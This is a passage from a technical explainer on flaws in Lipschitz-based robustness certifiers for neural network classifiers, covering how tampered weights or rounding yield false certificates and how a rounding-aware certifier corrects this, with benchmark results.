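The first is in the power iteration, where the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This hardly matters for ordinary weights, but when the weights are very small, the rescaled vector's length is noticeably less than 1, and the error builds up over the rounds. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code gave a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

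The second flaw appears when classes tie for the top score. When the code computes the score of GloRo's extra "not certified" class, it should exclude only the predicted class, but it excludes every class whose score equals the top score. If all the scores are equal, it excludes every class, so the extra class gets a score of minus infinity and the code certifies the input at any radius. Such an input can lie on the decision boundary, where the robust radius is 0. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

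The third comes from the limits of floating-point arithmetic. When the weights were about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest normal 32-bit value, the code rounded the Lipschitz constant to 0 and certified everything.

To show the effect of the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attack. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. In exact arithmetic, this changes neither the predictions nor the product bound. But the shrinking weights eventually triggered the normalisation error, and GloRo's code counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. For comparison, the best network that Leino and colleagues trained for this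 radius had a certified accuracy of 62.8%.

More rounds of power iteration would not have prevented this failure. It required someone to tamper with the weights, as an attacker might before publishing a network online. For untampered networks trained with GloRo, the verified certifier gave nearly the same results as the original code. It certified 95.74% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original, and 46.12% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.141, compared with 46.42%. The flaws are therefore no reason to abandon GloRo's training method, and Tobler and colleagues consider the original code adequate for training.

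Verification shows that a bound is not too low, but not how much too high it is. On the MNIST network, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images were robust at 0.3, so the certifier missed at most 1.72 percentage points.

### Rounding in the deployed network

The verified certifier computes exactly, but the network it certifies uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. A theorem about real numbers can therefore fail for the deployed program.

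The function (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 equals x in real arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In the 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so an x of 0.0312 gives 0, while an x of 0.0313 gives 0.0625. The same jump occurs between inputs that are even closer together, so no useful Lipschitz constant describes the computed function.

Researchers had already used rounding to produce false certificates from complete verifiers, which calculate robustness exactly in real arithmetic. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the robust radius, and this slack might have absorbed the rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on the three networks from the earlier study and found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard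 radii, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, then added biases to the output layer to cancel it. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. But subtracting large numbers left large rounding errors in the scores. For 24 of the certified images, a search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10.

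Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately. He first checks that no value can grow too large for the format. He then follows the largest possible error from layer to layer. Each layer can amplify the incoming error by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new error roughly in proportion to the size of the values it processes. The certificate requires

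computed margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every rival class, where L bounds the rate of change of that score difference. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. The proof needs both because it moves from the computed margin to the real one at the original input, applies the Lipschitz bound there, and returns to the computed margin at the perturbed input.

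### The cost in certificates and time

The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. The last column also uses measurements taken by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | With 64-bit measurements |
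|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certificates, while the EMNIST ByClass network, which has the same hidden layers, loses about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 images have larger norms, which increase the possible rounding error, and the certified radius for CIFAR-10 is smaller. On average, the deduction for rounding on CIFAR-10 was 1.09 times the margin that the radius itself requires, so a typical image needs a margin that would certify about twice the radius in exact arithmetic.

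These losses come from a worst-case bound on rounding, and most of the lost certificates were probably true. The CIFAR-10 bound appears loose even without rounding. Attacks fooled the network on 33.4% of the test images, and on another 20.5% the attacks failed but the real-number certifier could not certify the image.

A tighter method can lose more to rounding. DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between two lines, as CROWN does. When Murray ignored rounding, DeepPoly verified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images as correct and robust, compared with 36.0% for the Lipschitz method, though DeepPoly had an easier task because its region of perturbations lay inside the ℓ2 ball. With 32-bit rounding included, DeepPoly fell to 3.0%, and the Lipschitz method with 64-bit measurements fell to 27.5%. The 3.0% figure favors DeepPoly because the calculation left out some of the rounding.

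Accounting for rounding takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input, or up to 16 with the extra measurements. To bound the norms, Murray runs the large matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven limit on their error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours when Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions.

The two certifiers have different gaps. Tobler and colleagues verified their code but assumed exact arithmetic in the network. Murray's theory, which a proof assistant has checked, accounts for rounding, but his certifier is an ordinary Python program that nobody has formally verified. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, breaks these rules at 32 bits by replacing the very smallest numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in other software and extended the theory to cover this case.

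### Low-precision training

Rounding matters more as developers move large networks to shorter number formats. Hu and colleagues could train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but used 32-bit arithmetic for LiResNet on ImageNet because its values occasionally overflowed in bfloat16.

Murray's method certifies nothing at float16, which rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16. The false certificates he found at float16 had radii of up to about 0.009, or 6% of the usual radius of 36/255. If the radii grew in proportion to the rounding, they would reach about half of 36/255 in bfloat16. This extrapolates from small, fully connected networks and doesn't show that any LipNeXt certificate is false. Accelerator chips also often add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, and Murray leaves this case to future work.

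Training in low precision does not by itself invalidate a certificate. A certifier can bound the norms of the final weights in higher precision, and the deployed network can run in higher precision too. At 64 bits, Murray's certifier lost no certificates on any of his networks when it accounted for rounding.
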